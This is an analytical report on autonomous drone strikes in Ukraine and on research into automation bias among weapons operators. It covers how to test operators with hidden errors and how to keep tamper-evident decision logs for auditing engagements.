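Two cases from the war in Ukraine involved weapons that had no communications link by design. The first took place in 2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, but became public only in June 2026, when New Scientist published the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in a one-off test and switched them to an autonomous "Terminator mode". The drones had no connection to an operator and sent no video. Onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the Ukrainians concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

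The account rests on Kokhanovskyy alone, whose company makes such drones and who may gain from the publicity. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. No video exists, so the deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones found afterwards on a heavily contested battlefield, where something else could have killed the soldiers. Still, Kokhanovskyy volunteered the account at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, even though it described something his government forbids, and it is probably true in outline.

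The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that the drones flew without an operator. The drone that killed the three was one of about six flying together, and none of them transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images it used to stay on course. They could also read code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

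People had chosen the petrol station. On the final approach, the software was supposed to pick an object there, such as a propane tank. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target.

| | Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people decided | The area, the launch and the autonomous mode | The petrol station, the launch and the kinds of object to attack |
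| What the software decided | Which soldiers and vehicles to attack, and when | How to stay on course, and which object at the station to attack |
| Chance to stop it | None once the mode was on | None after launch |
| Main evidence | The maker's account and a later inspection by piloted drones | Wreckage, readable code and the absence of radio signals |

The Zaporizhzhia evidence is also limited because it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country was attacked. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, a missing antenna is physical evidence that others can check, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack.

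Calling the Zaporizhzhia drone "fully autonomous" may overstate its autonomy. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are a "specific group of targets", which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The Bakhmut drones, which attacked whatever they found in an area, were autonomous on any common definition. The three civilians in Zaporizhzhia seem to have died because the drone flew badly, not because the software classified them as targets. An operator with a working video link might have steered around the building, but would then have blown up propane tanks at a city petrol station.

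In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, liability depends only on what people did before launch, and that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for killings that nobody could foresee. Foreseeability is a real difficulty when a drone searches a wide area. The defence is weaker in Zaporizhzhia, because people who send explosives to a petrol station can expect civilians to be there, whatever steers the drone for the last few hundred metres.

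Such drones also leave the operators at the post less time for review. The jammer cut the number of approvers needed from five to two, but it has no effect on a drone without a radio link. If all ten drones in the next raid are of this kind, the operators will lose 6 seconds finding that out, and the post will again need five people to review them.

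## Testing whether people catch wrong recommendations

Giving an operator 12 seconds to review each drone helps only if the operator overrules the software when it is wrong. Suppose the camera shows a drone in a survey company's orange paint, but the software labels it "attack drone, 80 per cent" and recommends launching an interceptor. An operator who refuses has caught the error, but experiments and accidents suggest that some operators would approve the launch.

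Automation bias covers two mistakes. In an error of commission, the operator accepts a wrong recommendation, as with the orange drone. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, if the software dismisses a slow drone as a bird, an operator watching the empty target list instead of the camera can miss it. People also reject correct recommendations, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An operator who has seen the software mislabel a bird may later refuse to fire at a real attack drone.

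Requiring human approval can prevent wrongful engagements that the system recommends, but not its failures to recommend valid ones, and it lets people reject correct recommendations. Testers have to count these three errors separately because a measure that reduces one can increase another.

### How often people accept wrong advice

The US Navy had to decide how much advice to give operators of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile they can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, someone has to choose which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should rank the missiles. After 90 minutes of training and a quiz, 64 engineering students each chose a missile twice from a printed table. One version of the table only listed the missiles that could reach the target, and the other added circles showing how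 well each one fitted. For half of the students, the algorithm's recommendation was wrong because it could not take into account a piece of intelligence.

The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether it was right or wrong. The ranking had no significant overall effect on accuracy, but students given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a right one (p = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). The extra piece of intelligence may itself have made the task harder, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference. Cummings and Guerlain still removed the ranking from their next prototype, in which the software would find the usable missiles and leave the choice to the operator.

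People defer much more to advice when they have nothing to check it against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

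When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is worse than chance. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but nobody told them whether earlier answers had been correct, so they had no way to discover that its advice was worthless. Although Holbrook and colleagues note that the task does not resemble real military target identification, it is similar to the position of an approver who sees a label but no camera picture.

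The largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the experimenters attributed it to either an AI or a human analyst.

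People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was highest among people with some background in AI, at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The pattern is plausible, but background explained very little of the variation between people. Some of the advice was right, so a change of answer was not necessarily a mistake.

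### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

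The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice less than half as often as the public did, in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice compared with 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, about the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. This figure probably includes cadets who were already right and had no reason to change their answer, so it is not a true refusal rate. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so if the figure counted only refusals, cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The analysis also covers 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each,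 with AI advice in four of the nine conditions), so it can hardly be limited to rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet.

The same problem affects the rates for wrong advice, because someone who has already chosen the wrong answer cannot switch to it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If accuracy was similar in the main rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 11 per cent of their correct answers and the public about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough, since the practice rounds had no time limit, but they are easier to compare with the 58 and 67 per cent in Holbrook's experiments. They suggest that people keep a correct judgment much more often when they can still see the evidence for it.

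Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also came from one country and had professional reasons to take aircraft identification seriously.

### Omissions and tired operators

None of these experiments measured omissions, because participants always received a case to judge and so could not overlook one. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Its participants, military personnel who had trained for the task, searched sonar images of the sea floor for mine-like threats while software circled possible targets. The software missed some real targets and circled some harmless objects,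 at rates that matched systems in service. Participants pressed "accept" or "reject" for each circle.

The experimenters analysed results from 36 people, who each did four sessions during about 24 hours awake. One session, while they were alert, had no software cues. The cues did not improve detection in alert operators. As the operators grew tired, their accuracy with the cues stayed stable, but they became more confident about false alarms, so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

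Smith and colleagues did not test tired operators without cues, so it is unclear whether the cues kept accuracy from falling. The finding about confidence is more useful for an approval step. A second approver or a senior officer may ask how sure the operator is, and "very sure" is weaker evidence at five in the morning than at the start of the shift.

### What students and online samples can show about crews

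Trained crews may well do better than these samples. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. The bias was much weaker in other studies that combined real experts with realistic tasks. An operator who could kill a colleague by accepting a wrong recommendation has a much stronger incentive to check it than someone who earns money by finishing quickly.

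Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for trained identifiers because there is no reason to expect the two groups to perform the task differently. The study's practice scores weaken this argument. The 9,000 respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, even with feedback and no time limit. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The cadets averaged 77 per cent, which shows that the groups differ on this task.

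Other differences could make real crews miss more wrong recommendations than the experiments suggest. Participants in the aircraft experiments saw ten cases with an adviser that was often wrong, while a crew may spend months with software that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An operator who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row can reasonably expect the next one to be good, and so may not look at it carefully. Experiments also cannot reproduce the fear of being under attack.

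The aircraft and drone-strike experiments used scripted or random advice presented as AI. Real software makes errors that follow patterns, such as labelling everything from the north-east as hostile, and an experienced crew can learn some of these patterns. The published rates therefore cannot be applied to the post, but they do show that a commander should not assume operators catch nearly every error.

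### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the investigation found no fault in the ship's software or hardware. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. The ship's system had the correct altitude, but the display did not show how fast it was changing. Controllers had to calculate the change from readings taken at different times, in their heads, on paper or on a calculator, during a battle. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, also blamed stress and found that crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

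Kahn and colleagues instead write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. In Cummings's account, the crew misread correct data that the display presented badly. The difference matters to designers because telling a crew to trust the system would not help if the crew had misunderstood what it showed.

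During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the system misidentified them, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the Patriot's tracking and in its ability to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Citing a 2003 US Army report, Cummings writes that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that operators had only ten seconds to veto the system's solution and lacked training in supervising such a complex system. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

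*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* cites both cases as examples of people misconstruing information from automated systems. But the cases call for different remedies. The crew of the Vincennes needed a display that made the correct data obvious, such as an arrow with the word "climbing", and someone whose job was to question whether they were under attack. The Patriot crews needed a reason to doubt the classification, an independent source to check it against, and a default of holding fire. Training crews to be more sceptical of the machine might have helped in Iraq, but it would not have corrected the Vincennes crew's mistake.

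The post's screen should show whether the drone is climbing, descending or turning, so that the operator does not have to work it out from a column of numbers. The operator should also be able to contact the neighbouring unit easily, because presenting a wrong label more clearly only makes it more persuasive.

### A Ranger's case for human judgment

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos defends human judgment with an example of his own mistake. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his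 eyesight.

Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but opposes letting a machine make the decision. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work in open skies or on the ocean, but that close combat on the ground depends on inferring intention from context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Software compares the image with patterns it has learned, while a soldier can consider why the child is there.

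Soldiers also get such judgments wrong. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant after a firefight. CNA favours judging safeguards by whether they prevent mistaken engagements, instead of focusing on whether a human controls the process. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) likewise challenges objections to autonomous weapons that rest on machines not being human.

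The casualty figures are a good reason not to treat a human decision as a safeguard in itself, but they do not show that machines would have done better in the same places or that soldiers would have missed a machine's errors. Ramos's story is stronger evidence that people can answer for their decisions than that they decide accurately. He immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, which no software could have done. But he had still made the wrong decision, even with his experience and several sources that agreed. The snipers, the machine-gunners and Ramos may all have interpreted movement based on the same radio intercepts. Three reports that share one assumption are much weaker evidence than three independent reports, and the same applies to a classifier, a ranked list and a summary that all rely on one radar track.

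### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Showing uncertainty.* A general warning does not seem to be enough, since Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot that had told them it could make mistakes. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. In the matched public sample, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. People may therefore need training before they can use information about reliability. These experiments varied only the description of the adviser, so they do not show whether operators would respond well to a figure that changes with each drone, such as "hostile, 60 per cent". Such a figure is still worth showing, but a tester should check that operators refuse more often when the figure is lower. Long explanations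 may be counterproductive, since Kahn and colleagues note that mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Some designers avoid the problem by not recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the situation and leave the choice of action to the pilot. When the evidence about the drone's owner is weak, the screen at the post could list the effectors without ranking them. The operator would probably take longer to decide, which is acceptable with 200 seconds available but perhaps not with 30.

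Asking operators to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice may not be enough to make them defend it. Holbrook's participants gave their own answer first and still reversed it in most cases of disagreement. But because every participant answered first, the experiments do not show whether people would have deferred even more otherwise. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust in AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest two such measures that might work for weapons: giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request.

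Recording the operator's first judgment is useful even if it does not affect the decision, because it shows when the software changed the operator's mind. At the post, the operator could look at the camera picture and press "hostile", "not hostile" or "can't tell" before the software's label appeared. This would fit into a 12-second review if the operator was looking at the picture anyway.

The Patriot inquiry is the best argument for training crews with known software failures, since crews who had rarely practised with false alarms met one in combat. Lyell and Coiera's review also supports this training indirectly. If steady accuracy makes people less watchful, exercises in which the software sometimes fails may keep them checking. The direct evidence is mixed. Cummings cites one study in which training reduced automation bias and another that conflicts with it. Practice with the errors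 this software makes is probably more useful than lectures on automation bias, so the supplier should provide recordings of real errors.

Smith and colleagues' results support rotating operators in shorter shifts. Tired operators' confidence became less reliable, even though their ability to find targets did not noticeably decline, so they may be poor judges of when they need a break. The commander should therefore set the rotation in advance and not rely on operators to ask for relief. The experiment lasted a whole day and does not show whether shifts should last two hours or six. Operators who frequently move between posts may also never learn which local drones the software gets wrong.

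Cummings reports a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which some participants had to justify their strategies and results. Those participants made fewer errors of both commission and omission, and performed better overall. This is encouraging because few remedies have reduced both. Cummings also cites research on "social loafing", in which people feel less responsible when they work in a group, and recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision. That is a real objection to a two-person rule. If the post's missiles need two approvers, each should have to explain their own decision.

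*Protecting those who refuse.* Accountability could easily discourage refusals if officers demand an explanation for every refusal but never for an approval, because operators will learn that approving saves trouble. The commander should ask about both, and judge refusals by what the operator knew at the time. The case for protecting operators who refuse rests more on common sense than on experiments with weapons crews. In Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, as Cummings describes them, only 35 per cent of participants refused to give apparently painful electric shocks when the victim was in another room, although the experimenter was not their employer or commanding officer. This suggests that promising not to punish refusals may not be enough. Operators should also practise refusing, including when a senior officer is impatient.

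### A test with hidden errors

The studies don't show how often operators at the commander's own post will catch wrong recommendations, so the post has to measure this itself. The basic method is to run exercises in which most recommendations are right and some are wrong, without telling the operators which. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when errors will appear or how many to expect. The supervising officers shouldn't know either, because an approver may hear them hesitate.

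The test should contain the errors that the software is likely to make, at different levels of difficulty:

- a large bird labelled as a drone, which the camera shows clearly
- a track that has jumped from an attack drone to the surveyor's
- a friendly drone with a dead radio, which the neighbouring unit will claim if the operator telephones
- a hostile drone correctly labelled, but with an interception that would drop wreckage on the village
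- a hostile drone that the software discards, so that no prompt appears.

The operator must be able to discover each error from evidence available at the time, or the test measures luck. This is why Kahn and colleagues left out the rounds with a hidden feature. The discarded drone tests whether the operator notices omissions, and the tester should record whether the operator reports it without a prompt. The test also needs some correct recommendations that look odd, such as using the jammer on one drone to save the last interceptor for another. These show whether the operator understands the software or refuses whatever is unfamiliar.

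The tests have to match the pace of real duty, both fast and slow. Some sessions should reproduce a raid, with ten drones and 30 seconds to decide. Others should have two prompts in six hours, late at night, because boredom may be as dangerous as hurry. The operator should use the real screen, camera and telephone. Someone should physically disconnect the launchers before the exercise. Nobody should plant false tracks while the post is on live duty, because an operator who suspected a planted error might refuse to fire at a real attack.

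Suppose two operators each judge 200 recommendations over several sessions, of which 40 are wrong and 160 are right. The error rate, the interceptor's hit rate and the costs are the same as in the post's earlier example:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations refused | 28 of 40 (70%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Right recommendations refused | 16 of 160 (10%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
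| Harm avoided | $98 million | $126 million |
| Extra damage from refusals | $22 million | $112 million |
| Net benefit | $76 million | $14 million |

Operator B has the better catch rate but is much less useful for defending the depot, because they refuse half of the launches that would have protected it. An operator who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. For a strike on a house, where wrong approvals matter far more than wrong refusals, a commander might reasonably prefer operator B. The acceptable balance between the two errors depends on the use, and the commander should set it before seeing the results.

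The test also needs enough wrong recommendations. If an operator catches 28 of 40, the true catch rate probably lies between about 55 and 82 per cent. If the operator catches 7 of 10, the likely range is about 40 to 89 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the approval step works. But planting many errors makes operators more suspicious than they would be in normal operation. Testers can spread the 40 errors over many sessions, or they can combine the results of several operators, though an average can hide one person who approves everything.

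Finally, the tester should show some of the same tracks, without recommendations, to a comparable group of operators. Suppose 85 per cent of this group recognise the friendly drone as friendly, but only 60 per cent of the operators with the software refuse its recommendation to fire. The recommendation is then probably misleading operators, and the first thing to change is the screen. If only 60 per cent of each group recognise the drone, the operators need better evidence, such as sharper camera images or a live feed of the neighbour's flights. The commander should repeat the test after any significant change to the classifier or the cost model, because operators who have learned to catch the old version's mistakes may miss the new ones.

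## Recording decisions and auditing the record

Exercises with planted errors show how operators perform under test, but investigators depend on the decision log to find out what happened during a real operation. The log records what the system recommended, what the operator saw, what the operator decided and when. Someone who was never at the post should be able to reconstruct an engagement months later from the log alone.

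### What one entry has to hold

The log needs a copy of the screen as the operator saw it, as well as the sensor data. In the Vincennes case, sensor data alone would not explain why the crew misread a correct altitude.

The record also needs the exact software version and the cost weights in use, because an auditor who reruns the track on newer software may get a different recommendation. The AutoPractices Project's toolkit warns that AI systems may go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in use, as they collect new data and their models train on it. An auditor would then learn little about the model that ran that night from the version number in the purchase contract.

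The post's operators don't have to type a reason when they refuse an engagement, and they have no time to type one when they approve it. They can record their reasons for either decision in a short voice note afterwards. The note needs its own timestamp, because people who explain a decision later may partly be justifying it.

Suppose the drone from the first example arrives at 02:00. A complete entry might look like this:

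| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 413 |
| Detection | 02:00:00, radar track 1, 4 km away, 20 metres per second, heading for the depot |
| Software | Classifier 3.2.1, cost model 1.8 |
| Cost settings | Damage to depot $2,000,000; harm from a wrong kinetic hit $300,000 (headquarters lowered it from $5,000,000 at 17:42, no reason given) |
| Jammer | On at 02:00:16 under the commander's approval of 23:30; no effect by 02:00:22 |
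| Camera | Picture on screen at 02:00:21, too dark to show markings |
| Operator's first judgment | "Can't tell", 02:00:25 |
| Screen | From 02:00:26: "Attack drone, 80 per cent; hostile, 60 per cent"; copy attached |
| Options ranked | Interceptor $746,000; missile $572,000; hold fire $0 |
| Other evidence | Call to neighbouring unit at 02:00:30; answer at 02:00:46: no drones missing |
| Decision | Operator 7 (personal login) approves interceptor, 02:00:52 |
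| Reason | Voice note, 02:06: "Neighbour had nothing up, and jamming didn't touch it" |
| Launch and result | Launch 02:00:57; hit over the fields 02:01:17 |
| Outcome | 07:40: wreckage is a friendly reconnaissance drone with a dead radio, from a unit not on the post's call list |

The operator destroyed a friendly drone, but it is hard to blame them entirely, given the entry. They considered the recommendation for 26 seconds, telephoned the neighbouring unit and fired while the drone was still over the fields. But they treated the failure of the jamming as a sign of hostility, although a dead radio explains it equally well. Trainers could work on that inference.

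The cost settings may matter more. The software would have recommended holding fire once the jamming had failed if the harm figure had been above about $2.96 million, and the old figure was $5,000,000. Nobody at the post changed that figure. If the log had left out the cost settings, investigators would probably have looked no further than the operator.

The entry can't prove that the operator studied the camera picture, or that the 60 per cent influenced the decision. The AutoPractices toolkit suggests using something like the "black boxes" of civil aviation to record events from the viewpoint of the people involved, as well as technical data. At the post, that could mean recording what the operator says during an engagement. The toolkit adds that such a recorder need not be a physical device and could send data to remote storage. Where jamming is likely, the post should also keep a local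 copy.

### Clocks and tampering

The radar, the screen and the launcher each have a clock, and these clocks drift apart. If the screen's clock runs six seconds ahead of the launcher's, the approval at 02:00:52 is stamped 02:00:58, one second after the launch at 02:00:57, and a proper approval looks as if somebody entered it afterwards. The devices should take their time from one reference clock at the post, because jamming can block satellite time signals, and the log should record each device's clock error at the start of the shift. If every clock may be wrong by up to one second, an investigator can't tell which of two events came first when their timestamps are less than two seconds apart.

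Tamper-evidence means that changes to the record leave traces. The usual method is a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from an entry. If somebody changes 02:00:52 to 02:00:42, the entry's hash comes out completely different. Each new entry includes the previous entry's hash, so if entry 413 is changed, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 414.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. To make such changes detectable, the post can send its latest hash to an outside office every hour. The office cannot read the log from a hash, so this reveals nothing about the radar or the operators. Any later change to entries made before the hash was sent will show, but changes to entries made since then may not.

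An auditor cannot use a hash to confirm that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or to find an engagement that was never logged. Both checks require a second source, such as a count of the interceptors in stock. If the log shows one launch since the last delivery but two interceptors are missing, either the log is wrong or the storeroom has lost or miscounted an interceptor.

### What an approval rate can show

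Suppose the log holds 1,000 recommendations to launch an interceptor, about 20 months' worth at the post's usual rate, and the operators approved 990. The 99 per cent approval rate alone doesn't show how often the software was right or how well the operators caught its errors. If every recommendation was right, all ten refusals were mistakes. If exactly ten were wrong, the operators may have caught them all. If 50 were wrong, the operators caught at most ten and approved at least 40.

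The outcome field therefore matters as much as the decision. If $R$ is the number of refusals and $K$ is the number of approvals that later proved wrong, then:

$$\text{catch rate} \le \frac{R}{R+K}$$

If wreckage shows that 30 approvals were wrong, the catch rate was at most 10/(10 + 30) = 25 per cent. Approvals with unknown outcomes can only lower this maximum. A unit's operators will therefore seem better than they are if the unit doesn't look for wreckage, which is a good reason to make someone outside the unit responsible for looking.

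This calculation gives a maximum but no minimum, because some of the ten refusals may have been mistakes. An estimate of the catch rate itself requires recommendations that the tester knows to be wrong, as in the hidden-error exercises. Suppose an exercise hides 40 and the operators catch 12. The catch rate is 30 per cent, but the sample is small. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

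$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate (0.3), $n$ is the number of planted errors (40), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is about 18 to 45 per cent.

The auditor can then combine the exercise results with the log. If all ten real refusals were right and operators on duty also catch 30 per cent of errors, the software made about 33 wrong recommendations and the operators approved about 23 of them. At the two ends of the interval, they approved about 12 or about 45. The true uncertainty is wider, because ten is a small number and people may be more alert in an exercise. Even so, a commander who has confirmed only three wrong engagements in those 20 months should suspect there are more to find.

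### Warning signs in the log

Some patterns should prompt an auditor to visit the post, though each may have an innocent explanation:

- Decision times never vary. If approvals nearly always follow within half a second of the camera picture, the operators are waiting for the button to become active and not looking at the picture. Difficult cases should take longer than easy ones.
- The reasons are identical. Forty voice notes of "hostile, confirmed" may mean forty similar drones, or a phrase that nobody questions.
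- Refusals cluster on one person. If five operators handle equal shares of the prompts and one of them made at least eight of the ten refusals, chance alone would produce such a cluster about one time in 2,600. That operator may be overcautious, may work the shift when friendly drones fly, or may be the only one who checks.
- Approvals have later times than the launches they approve. If the clocks agree, either the weapon fired without approval or somebody filled in the record afterwards.
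- Entry numbers are missing, or the system was in automatic mode for longer than any approval allowed.

An auditor should use signs such as fast approvals to decide which approvals to examine, but should not turn them into targets. Operators who know that headquarters counts a fast approval as a fault can wait four seconds and then press the button without looking at anything.

### Recording refusals as a "risk of inaction"

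Rules about what people must write down can also influence what they decide. For example, Defense Secretary Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 5 November 2026 requires officials to record delays and denials of requests as a "risk of inaction" and report them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

A "denial" here is the refusal of a request for institutional permission to use a system at all, not an operator's refusal to fire. The memo updates one of 28 September. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a reprint of the department's summary, lists the four kinds of approval that the September version aimed to speed up: permission to operate on the department's networks, use of radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. According to the summary, the memo does not change the policies and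 procedures for operational use. If the post were an American base, the memo would cover a request to bring in a new jammer but not the operator's refusal to launch an interceptor at 02:00.

Other rules govern the decision to act against a drone over US territory. According to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, from the Department of War (a name the Pentagon now also uses), guidance of 8 December 2025 replaced about ten older memos and gave commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace.

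The September memo also set deadlines. If an approving office does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

The November changes mostly concerned lawyers. Vincent reports that the corrected copy removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, including a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. This may only be tidying up, but it gives the task force, whose job is to remove delays, a larger part in the paperwork.

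Recording a delay makes the official who caused it answerable for it. Otherwise, an official who leaves a request for a jammer unanswered may never hear about the drone it would have stopped. A June 2025 White House executive order described drone incursions over critical infrastructure, including military bases, as frequent and often unidentified. An article on the task force's first six months, published by the US Air Force's Air University, cites an inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed. The task force's spokesman described recording delays in this way as "treating administrative delay as risk", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

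The weakness is that the department's summary mentions no matching report for approvals, while an official who denies a request has to send the task force a written rationale. The task force will still receive some information about the dangers of acting, because the September memo makes it the repository for hazard assessments and approved safety measures. But those documents contain predictions of possible problems rather than records of actual ones.

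A balanced log would record, for approvals and denials alike, the risks of using the system, the risks of not using it, and what happened later. The outcomes would include jammers that interfered with civil aircraft or interceptors that hit the wrong drone after an approval, and incursions that the base could not stop after a denial. Aviation officials already have to consider the risks of use. *US vows to speed up deployment of counter-drone systems to address threats* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration is testing such systems to understand them before federal agencies use them, and has approved more than 1,000 counter-drone coordinations with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Like the post's 990 approvals, that number does not show whether the decisions were good unless the refusals and outcomes are recorded too.

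At the post, the same one-sided rule would encourage operators to approve doubtful targets. A log that recorded only wrongful launches would encourage them to refuse such targets, and hostile drones would reach the depot. Operators should therefore have to record the same voice note whether they approve or refuse a target.

### What existing rules require

The audit requirement in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 falls under a principle of traceability and extends to methods and design documents. It mostly concerns how developers built a system, so an auditor could satisfy it by examining a classifier's training data without learning what the operator saw during an engagement.

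The directive's rules for fielded weapons come closer to requiring a decision log. The Pentagon's director of operational testing sets standards for collecting data on weapons in service, and programmes must watch for changes that call for new tests. A programme could meet those standards with well-designed engagement logs, but neither the directive's policy rules nor its list of responsibilities requires an entry for each engagement.

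The AutoPractices toolkit recommends logging the targeting process, with stricter documentation for systems that carry higher risk. It also recommends that a panel of military, legal, technical and political experts use the data to decide whether to keep, change or withdraw a system. The toolkit distinguishes these suggestions for good practice from legal obligations.

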